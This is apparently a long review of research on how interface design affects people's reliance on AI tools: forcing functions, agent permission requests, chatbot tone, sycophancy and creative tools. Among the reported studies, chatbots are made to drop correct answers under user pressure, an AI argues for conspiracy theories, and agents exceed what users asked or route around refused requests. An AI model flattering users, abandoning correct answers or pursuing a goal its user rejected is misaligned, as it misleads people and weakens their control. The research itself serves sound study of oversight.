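When two models know equally much, however, how often they guess instead of declining to answer can matter more than anything in the interface. Suppose each model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 84 answers, of which 24 are wrong. If the second guesses on 4% of the rest, it gives about 62 answers, of which 2 are wrong. The second model's users have to look elsewhere for 38 answers instead of 16, but about 97% of the answers they get are right, compared with 72% for the first. A notice that "AI can make mistakes"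 would be equally true of both models, so it wouldn't help users tell them apart.

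## Does making people stop and think help?

A cognitive forcing function makes users do something before they can accept an output, so it is harder to ignore than a warning or hedged wording. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

AI tools can apply it in four main ways:

- The user answers first and then sees the AI's answer, so that it doesn't become the starting point for her own.
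- The user waits for the AI's answer and may form a guess in the meantime.
- The user has to ask for the AI's answer. People sometimes resist advice they didn't want, and they may think harder about advice they requested.
- The user sees the output but has to respond to a question about it, such as what the AI has assumed.

Making users wait or give their own answer first adds no information about the output. It can help only if they know or can see something they would otherwise have overlooked.

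### Meals with a hidden ingredient

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave good advice on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else.

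Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the same advice. A comparison group had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

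Forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, a statistically significant drop. The three designs didn't differ clearly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people who used it with a forcing function still did much worse than people without AI.

Forcing functions also made almost no difference to the total score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On the rest, the averages imply that people with a forcing function did slightly worse, removing the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. This is a rough estimate, but it would explain why a 19-point gain on the meals the AI got wrong barely changed the total.

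Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the differences were small. People rated the system as more complex with a forcing function (2.95 out of 5) than without one (2.64), while the drops in their trust and their wish to use it were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this could just mean that trusting people accept more errors.

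The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the right replacement. That share rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy hard thinking more, and from 3% to 6% among those who enjoy it less, though the smaller rise could be chance. The two groups' gains were closer for choosing the ingredient alone, where both improved significantly, by 21 and 17 points respectively.

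### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside their work, and users can accept a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a city council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts followed the faulty plans.

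Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was to use. What happened next depended on their group:

| Group | People | What they did before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose a step and identified what the AI had assumed |
| What if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the "what if" question |

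Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted work with a planted error, and as underreliance when someone rejected work without one.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, and no other difference in overreliance was statistically significant. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but the effect size suggests a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless the rates were very high or very low. Neither question clearly reduced overreliance compared with no question, so the researchers' conclusion that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than the result. Underreliance was also lowest in the assumptions group and was highest in the control group, but those differences could be due to chance.

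A further analysis in the paper, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In it, people in the assumptions group were less likely than the control group to judge the work correctly (an odds ratio of 0.45). People also judged faulty work more accurately than sound work, the reverse of the raw figures. The researchers may have coded the outcome backward, in which case the adjusted analysis would favor the assumptions question. As printed, it leaves the benefit in doubt.

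The questions didn't noticeably add to the mental load of the tasks, which was similar overall in all four groups. People did find answering the assumptions question alone less demanding than answering both. Ghosh and colleagues say that users thought the "what if" question was more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference wasn't significant. People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, even though the combination didn't clearly reduce overreliance.

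In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both questions, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred "what if". One participant had skimmed a draft and felt unsure how to begin checking it. The question prompted them to return to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that wasn't in the source material. Another said the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

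The researchers think that looking for assumptions suits reviewing a plan because the assumptions are already in its steps, whereas imagining a different outcome takes more work. The assumptions question was also more specific, because a language model had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan, while the "what if" question came from a general template. People may have done better with the assumptions question simply because the options showed them what to look for.

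### When a pause doesn't help

Other experiments have found no clear benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing functions did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy hard thinking less than others do.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied text instead of decisions. They asked 34 of their colleagues at a large company to answer employees' questions about topics such as vacation and health insurance. Each person wrote eight answers with a reference document and an AI suggestion, which was a hallucination half the time. For half of the tasks, they also had one of three aids. Some had to write their own answer first,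 some had to read the document first, and some saw the sentences most similar to the AI's suggestion highlighted.

Answers scored an average of 5.77 out of 6 for quality when the suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. None of the aids significantly reduced this gap. The same four questions always came with hallucinations, so part of the gap may be because those questions were harder.

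There was also little overreliance to prevent. People used sound suggestions about 92% of the time and hallucinated ones only about 13% of the time (about 18 of 136 cases). They had the reference document in front of them and were told to check it. A forcing function can help more when people would otherwise accept most errors, as in the meal experiment.

But some of those 18 or so cases show how answering first can fail. One person first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's suggestion and replaced this honest answer with a false claim about benefits. Others kept their own correct answer and added the AI's wrong one. One reply told an employee to use the corporate card for a hotel on a personal trip, and then to book it with a personal card.

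The user's knowledge probably explains much of the difference between these results. People working without the AI removed the right ingredient from 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, and the food the AI missed was visible in the photo. A pause gave people using the AI a chance to check the photo themselves. But someone who doesn't know a company's benefits policy won't learn it by thinking for 30 seconds. People predicting whether a patient will become violent probably have even less to check, and extra thought may only give them more reasons to agree with the AI.

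Committing to an answer may also change how much people rely on the AI without making them better at spotting its errors. Guo and colleagues found this when they reanalyzed the predictions about re-arrest. Designers could avoid this by pointing users to a likely error, as the list of assumptions may have done.

The trip and presentation experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared pointing out a problem with also making people respond to it. A cartoon watchdog barked when it detected that the chatbot might be manipulating the user, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. It named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider the exchange. Some people could dismiss the message, while others had to type a reply before continuing. Each group had 30 people.

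People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without the watchdog and 53.7% of the time with the message they could dismiss, a significant drop. With the compulsory reply, they followed it 63.0% of the time, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other rates. The compulsory reply therefore had no visible benefit, though the experiment was too small to show that it did harm.

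Replying was also tedious. Judging by the watchdog's error rates, people in that group had to type about 13 replies over 28 chatbot messages, and nearly four of those replies followed messages that the researchers hadn't scripted to be manipulative. The system accepted any text, so a user could type "ok" and continue without thinking.

Making people finish an explanation themselves can help, but apparently less than showing them a full one. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. A partial explanation led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but a full explanation worked better still. As in the maze experiments, making errors easier to see helped more than making people work to find them.

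### Showing writers how much they borrow

Welzel and Vincent built an editor that is meant to get people to think but, unlike a forcing function, never stops them from copying. A writer pastes in any AI text she has consulted, and bars beside her draft show how similar the two are as she types. The bars cover the same four kinds of similarity as their main experiment, including wording and meaning.

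Welzel and Vincent tested the editor with the bars on only four university students, who each wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice while thinking aloud. The 47 people in the main experiment didn't use it. One student saw a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to push the bars down. A third looked at them and said, "I could rely more on it". The test shows that students notice the bars and may act on them, but nobody has compared their writing with that of people using an ordinary editor.

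A low bar could also falsely reassure a writer who has only reworded the AI's argument. It would be more useful to know whether students who used the editor could defend their argument a week later.

### Approving what an agent does

An *agent* is an AI tool that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. An agent can do damage, such as deleting a folder, before anyone checks its work, whereas wrong text does none until someone uses it. Many agents therefore ask for permission as they work, and each request is supposed to make the user stop and think.

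Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests. That figure doesn't show how many they read, because approving 97% would be about right if nearly all the requests were safe.

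Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fast clickers may reach 50 requests sooner, so part of this drop could come from differences between testers. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the requests with its own automated check. Even so, 86.4% of testers did not refuse the command, which is a very high rate of overreliance given that the requests exist only to make people check.

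The habit of approving requests without reading them is easy to understand. Suppose one request in 300 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. A careful user spends 50 minutes reading for every dangerous request she finds. The other 299 times, she learns that she could have clicked "approve" without reading. The dangerous request appears in the same box with the same button, which she may already have pressed hundreds of times that day. Refusing also stops the work she wants done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, rather than growing trust.

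Some users turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

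Reading a request may not help much either. In 31 of the 290 reports, the request contained too little information for the user to make an informed choice. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A review of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that some products ask users to allow an action without giving any context. Others show the raw command, which programmers may understand but most other people won't.

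Agents can also do too much without breaking any rule. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* let an agent work in a folder and found that it did more than they had asked. If a user refuses an agent's request, the agent normally looks for another way to reach the same goal. That is useful if the user objected to a particular command, but not if they objected to the goal.

One alternative is to ask the user to approve the whole plan once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may read a plan more closely because it is in ordinary language and shows what the work is leading to. Plans may also need changing more often. People missed planted errors in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, which suggests that a quick look at a plan is not enough. An agent can still make a mistake while following a good plan.

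Another option is to let software decide which actions need attention. The review describes this as the only approach that promises both low fatigue and high security, but it found no product that used it. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, does something similar. An automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

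### Saving pauses for risky steps

The results of the meal experiment allow a rough estimate of how much time pauses take and how much they help. Suppose someone answers 100 questions with a 30-second wait before each one, and waiting works as well as the three forcing functions did on average. She would spend 50 minutes waiting and get about one more question right. If the tool could pause only on the 25 questions it gets wrong, she would wait 12.5 minutes and get nearly five more right, because the pauses would no longer make her reject good advice.

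No tool can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, but even a rough signal could put most pauses where they're useful. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forcing functions only when the AI's confidence isn't high. The earlier rule for checking applies here with a small change. A pause is worth adding if the chance of an error, times the *increase* in the chance of catching it, times the loss, outweighs the time and effort the pause takes.

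When an agent asks for permission, its user loses more than the seconds it takes to read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent requests prevent people from starting a long task and walking away. If an agent asks for permission two minutes after its user leaves for an hour's lunch, it does nothing for 58 minutes.

Reducing the number of requests isn't enough on its own. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, and the user reacts like Anthropic's testers. Once she has seen 50 requests, she has about a 5% chance of catching the dangerous one. If an automated filter cuts the requests to ten and keeps the dangerous one 90% of the time, her chance triples to about 15%, because people caught about 17% of dangerous requests early in a session. That is still poor. If the ten requests also came with explanations of their consequences clear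 enough that she caught 60% of the dangerous ones she saw, her chance would be 54%.

The filter also has to keep the approval requests that help prevent attacks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, using assumptions about how quickly users tire. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions the agent could take without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. An attacker could also split a large payment into small ones that needed no approval, unless there was a limit on the total.

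Selective pauses may also lead people to take the absence of a pause as a sign that an output is safe, much as they may have trusted the words that uncertainty highlighting left unmarked. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, people who had to write first on some tasks used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks where they didn't have to, compared with 42% for people in the highlighting group on tasks without highlighting. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but the researchers suspect that people were making up for the extra effort of writing first.

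It is often easier to tell whether a user can undo an action than whether the action is a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that an agent's request for approval should show whether the action can be undone. An agent that renames files in a folder with a backup can go ahead, because its user can restore the old names in a minute. An agent about to email 4,000 customers should stop and show its user the message, the number of recipients and a warning that the email can't be unsent.

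Some people already choose which tasks to check step by step. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he turns auto mode off and checks each step himself.

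## Do a tool's role and manner of speaking change reliance?

A tool's manner of speaking affects every reply, whereas pauses and permission requests interrupt users only occasionally. It also suggests what sort of help to expect. For example, two email programs could run on the same model. One shows gray text that the user can accept by pressing Tab. The other has a woman's name and photo, calls itself the user's partner, and sends a reply before telling the user, "I've dealt with your landlord." The second program's user may well assume that somebody with judgment has read the landlord's message.

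Users can infer a tool's role from its name, its avatar, its use of "I", a label such as "assistant" or "partner", and whether it acts or only suggests. Making the role clear is one of IBM's four strategies for trust and reliance. A label can mislead if it doesn't match what the tool does. For example, users may expect an email "assistant" to show them a draft before sending anything.

### Names, pronouns and labels

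Many of these signals encourage anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to a machine. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviors in GPT-4o's conversations with simulated users. Relationship-building was the most common category. The study counted "I" separately because it was so frequent.

Removing "I" is easy but may have little effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cohn and colleagues replaced "the system" with "I". The change didn't make the tool seem more human overall, and its effects on how accurate or risky people thought the tool was were small and sometimes opposite. In another experiment, a chatbot with a human name, informal language and conversational cues did seem more human, but the researcher changed all of these together, so their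 separate effects are unknown. Using "I" can even reduce overreliance, as it did in the medical experiment with "I'm not sure".

Descriptions can also make a tool sound human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) identifies two signs of this: a verb that people strongly associate with human activity, and a sentence in which the AI performs the action. "The assistant understands your contract" has both, while "you can use this tool to search your contract" has neither.

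Chen and colleagues found that presenting language models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. People who saw the models presented as machines relied less on inconsistent responses. This would be a sign of better judgment if they still relied on sound responses as much as before.

### An AI described as having values

In one experiment, a human-like description of an AI tool reduced people's reliance on it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, had 149 people in India and the United States each write two short texts, on topics such as a favorite food or a request for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time.

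Before writing, some participants saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, such as its ratings of the importance of family, work and religion. The charts showed GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One group saw only the charts. Another answered the same questions before seeing the charts, and a third did the same but also saw their own answers next to the AI's. A comparison group saw no charts.

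AI suggestions made up 36.4% of the average text in the comparison group and 23.8% in the group that saw only the charts, which is about a third lower. Across all three groups with charts, the share was 20% lower on average, but only the charts-only group differed significantly from the comparison group. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test apparently treated the 158 texts as if each came from a different person, when 79 people had written two each.

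People who saw only the charts accepted 7.7% of suggestions, versus 8.7% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's share of the text may therefore have fallen mainly because people added more words of their own. About 60% of their texts included personal stories or specific reasons, versus 39% in the comparison group.

Gao and colleagues think the charts may have made people realize that the AI couldn't express their values well. In line with this, people whose social values differed more from those in the charts used less AI text. The researchers suggest that comparing the AI's values with their own may have made the AI seem more like a person to participants, and so more trustworthy, or that the comparison oversimplified people's values. They didn't test these explanations.

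The experiment shows that people relied less on the AI, but it doesn't show that they got better at telling good suggestions from bad. Most suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so the charts gave people little help in deciding which to reject. Less AI text probably suited this task, because the researchers had said they were collecting personal stories. But someone who needs help with English might miss useful suggestions by relying less on the AI.

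### A chatty health assistant that gives false advice

Mengqi Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false information. (This is a different Liao from the author of the lecture slides.) Their preregistered experiment, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, had 477 participants, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. One of the assistant's false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026).

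According to the Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), everyone saw the same scripted exchange, but the more conversational version recalled details from earlier in the chat, added greetings and small talk, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if typing.

People trusted the more conversational version more, although the paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the increase. The conversational manner didn't make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective, according to Век. Liao and Sundar attribute the increase in trust to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. But participants answered the questions about trust and about machines after the same conversation, so trusting the assistant might have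 made it seem less mechanical, rather than the reverse.

The researchers also varied how people could verify the information:

- no verification option
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people had to click to check the information
- a button that they could click if they wanted to

The icon alone didn't lower trust. People who clicked a button to verify the information found it less credible and trusted the assistant less. When clicking was optional, 61 of 122 people clicked. Those 61 may already have been more skeptical, so the version with compulsory clicking is the better test of whether checking itself lowers trust.

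The experiment tested only false information, so any loss of trust looked like an improvement. It can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt correct advice, or whether a conversational manner would have helped them accept correct advice. It also measured what people thought of the advice, not whether they would act on it.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) also found that cues to verify an answer did not make people more likely to do so. People were more likely to verify when they already doubted the information, and less likely when the sources looked credible.

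### Warm answers to factual questions

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured what people did with answers from a warm or a neutral chatbot. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot was wrong on half of them. The warm answers had the same content as the neutral ones, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

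People's odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. It also raised the odds of accepting a right answer by a factor of about 1.9, nearly as much as for a wrong answer, though the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong. It had no significant effect on how many questions they got right or on whether they visited other sources.

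If both effects are real, their value depends on the tool's reliability. Suppose a user accepts 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With a warm chatbot, these figures would rise to about 89% and 67%. If each chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions, she accepts about eight more right answers and two more wrong ones with the warm one. If each is right on only 50, she accepts about four more right answers and nine more wrong ones.

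The evidence for these effects is limited. Warmth had a significant effect in only one of eight main analyses. People also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of a cold one. Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the chatbot's manner. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never opened any.

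### Flattery and the company's interests

Chatbots can also please users by agreeing with them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly agreeable, and one was instructed to be strongly agreeable.

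All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when no user pressured them. The researchers then had a simulated user repeatedly challenge each version's answers to another set of questions and argue for a different answer. In a separate study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
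|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the objective version lowest, although it kept to correct answers far better than the others. The agreeable versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. But participants hadn't seen the versions abandon correct answers, so the ratings don't show that they preferred errors. They may also have rated the objective version lower because of its tone rather than because it disagreed.

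A company that chose between these versions by user ratings would reject the most accurate one. The company benefits when people enjoy a conversation and come back, while the user bears much of the harm from any error she misses. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. This is a conflict of interest, because a manner that users like can also make them check less.

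People can even give higher ratings to a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Those who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

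The evidence that people like agreeable chatbots is stronger than the evidence that agreeable chatbots make people check less. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the four versions in how often people changed their opinions. In their second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. People with the objective version lengthened their drafts by about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly agreeable one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI. Flattery may have had little chance to do harm in these tasks, since the opinions had no correct answer and the emails were fairly easy to write. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task.

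### Conversation can also help people question a tool

A conversational tool lets people ask what an answer means, request evidence or point out a mistake. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who sent the chatbot more messages got more questions right, whereas people who opened more ordinary web pages did not. This is only a correlation, and it wasn't significant when right and wrong chatbot answers were analysed separately. The warm chatbot also didn't make people significantly more likely to send it a message, so even if asking questions helps, that isn't a reason to add emojis.

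Conversation can also teach people to resist false claims. The University of Oulu's *Research: AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* describes an experiment in which 65 people tried a chatbot designed to do this. Talking with it increased their resistance to health misinformation more than reading educational material or writing an essay did. However, the benefit may not last without the chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that such conversations can correct beliefs without making people better at judging new claims.

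Conversation with an AI model can spread errors as well as correct them. In a study by Costello and colleagues, models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting one, which suggests that designers should work on accuracy as well as tone.

Designers can also keep the useful parts of conversation without the flattery. A pharmacy's chatbot could let a customer correct the name of a medicine or ask why two medicines don't mix, without praising the question or pretending to type. To test whether this helps, researchers would need to give people both right and wrong advice and count how much of each they accept.

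## Which features change how people rely on image and music tools?

Image and music tools mostly produce pictures or sound, so the tone of their wording matters less than how many results they show, which parts users can change and what users have to supply. Designers hope that such features will help people choose more carefully. Most experiments have relied on users' reports of whether they felt in control or felt that the result was theirs, and few have measured how much weak work users kept.

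### Several results at once

Midjourney usually generates four pictures for each prompt. Weisz and colleagues recommend generating several outputs because it raises the chance that one fits. They also advise designers to point out how outputs from the same prompt differ.

Extra results help less when they are alike. Suppose a poster designer would be happy with 30% of a generator's pictures. If it makes four pictures that vary independently, there is a 76% chance that she will like at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). If it uses one composition per prompt and changes only small details, she will tend to like all four or none, and her chance stays close to 30%. She may still feel that she chose carefully, because she compared four pictures and turned down three.

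*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) describes Cococo, a music editor for beginners that offers three versions of a passage by default. When the passage was short compared with the music around it, the versions were often repetitive because few notes fitted. The researchers therefore added a slider that lets users ask for music more or less like an example. Cococo also lists the original passage with the new versions, so users can easily reject all the new ones.

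Comparing versions can show people when to stop trying. After hearing several poor versions, one participant concluded that the notes already in place left the AI no good options. Having a choice may also make people feel that the work is their own, even if they never use it. Another participant felt ownership of the music partly because "there are options, but I don't feel like I have to use them".

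People can also lose track of their work when they generate more results. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *PromptMap* that users may find nothing useful after many hours and hundreds of images, and may forget what they have tried. Their tool draws a user's prompts as a tree, with each new prompt branching off the earlier one it came from. A user could then at least see that forty images came from the same idea.

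### Ideas before pictures

Several newer image tools try to reduce design fixation by changing what happens before the user settles on a picture. *Expandora* (Choi, 2025) describes a tool that lets users ask for variety directly. They select part of a prompt, choose whether to add detail or see alternatives, and set how novel the results should be. In a test with eight people, users were more satisfied than with an ordinary interface and tried more prompts. Their prompts were also more varied, though that doesn't guarantee varied designs.

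*Inkspire* suggests concrete objects for an abstract theme, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car, and generates a new design after each stroke of the user's sketch. It then reduces that design to rough lines under the user's canvas, because professional designers had said that generated pictures looked "too complete" to build on.

Twelve people, half of them professional designers, designed a lamp on the theme of serenity and a chair on the theme of fluidity, using Inkspire for one and a simpler tool for the other. They rated Inkspire higher for exploring ideas (5.83 out of 7, compared with 3.83), and their prompts varied more when they used it. With the simpler tool, one participant began with "serenity lamp" and kept adding details such as clear glass and a black base. The same person tried silk, a river and a waterfall for the chair when using Inkspire. But Inkspire had suggested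 those words, and nobody scored the finished designs for fixation.

The simpler tool also let people sketch. They drew about 60 strokes with it, compared with 17 in Inkspire, and many worked at length on a single idea. Sketching first may do little to reduce fixation unless something also prompts people to try another direction.

*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that an image tool can widen people's ideas. Its tool, HAICo, shows a grid of idea cards before it makes a full picture. The ideas come from distant subjects such as mythology, historical events and internet jokes. For a poster about spending less time on phones, one card suggested the "interrupting cow" from a well-known joke. Twenty-four people without formal training in art or design made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT.

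| | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ideas tried | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Novelty of the posters (1–5) | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Variety among one person's posters (0 = identical) | 0.36 | 0.48 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The posters didn't differ significantly in usefulness. Similarly, the AI-assisted ads in the experiment by Fu and colleagues seemed more creative but no more effective. Neither tool could make several pictures at once, so a larger choice of pictures doesn't explain HAICo's advantage.

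The raters didn't know which tool had produced which poster, but four of the five had taken part in the experiment, so they may have recognized the kind of idea HAICo suggests. The measure of variety compared each person's posters only with one another. If ten people all chose the cow, each person's set could still count as varied even though all ten sets included a similar poster.

The new ideas came largely from the tool, and two participants felt they were curating its ideas more than having their own. This is a reasonable way to get an unusual poster, but it means relying on the AI for the idea as well as the picture. Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already knew what they wanted.

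Users can also ask an ordinary chatbot for ideas first, and eight participants planned to do this in future. The wording of the request probably matters. When Wen and colleagues told a model to draw on distant subjects, its ideas were more varied than when they asked it to be creative and diverse.

*FocusGen* (2026) criticizes earlier exploration tools for basing their suggestions on what the user typed, which keeps people within their existing way of thinking. Someone who asks for a friendly robot may get twelve versions of a robot when an owl would have suited the project better.

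### Redoing one part and keeping the rest

Users who can only change an output as a whole have to accept its faults or throw away its good parts. Controls that let them change one part at a time are meant to avoid this. Adobe's Generative Fill, for example, lets people regenerate a selected area of a picture in Photoshop.

Louie and colleagues saw the need for such controls when they watched 11 novices compose with an AI that filled in all the missing music at once. One novice found it "hard to identify the specific note that is off". Another wrote a dark, suspenseful phrase, and the AI added music suited to an upscale restaurant.

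Cococo therefore lets users choose which of four voices the AI should write, and for which beats. Sliders make the result happier or sadder, more conventional or more surprising, and closer to or further from an example. Two of the three sliders work by adjusting the model's probabilities for each note:

new probability ∝ model's probability × slider's weight

Suppose the model gives the notes C, E and G probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The example contains a C, and the user asks for something different, so the slider gives C a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 1. Multiplying each probability by its weight and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 23%, 58% and 19%. C is now less likely, but the AI can still use it where it fits the surrounding music much better than the other notes.

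In the main experiment, 21 novices each wrote one piece with Cococo and one with a basic editor. They chose a picture for each piece to match and had 15 minutes per piece. Both editors used the same AI model and let people erase a section and have the AI rewrite it.

| Rating out of 7 | Basic editor | Cococo |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was controllable | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| The composition was mine | 3.8 | 5.2 |
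| Trust in the AI's capability | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| The composition felt complete | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| The composition felt unique | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Every difference except uniqueness was significant. Trust rose even though the model was the same. Some of the increase may have been justified, since people could get closer to what they wanted, but no one else judged the music, so the experiment can't show whether trust became better calibrated or just higher.

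Many participants built their pieces one voice at a time and listened after each addition. One said this made it easier to "understand what is coming from where" when something sounded wrong. In terms of the earlier rule for checking, working this way makes a fault easier to find (a higher d) and reduces the effort of looking for it (a lower c).

Some participants still deferred to the AI, and controls don't help much if users think its version must be right. One participant let it write three voices together, assuming it would know how to combine them, and another worried that a small edit might "mess the whole thing up". Some blamed poor results on the notes they had written themselves.

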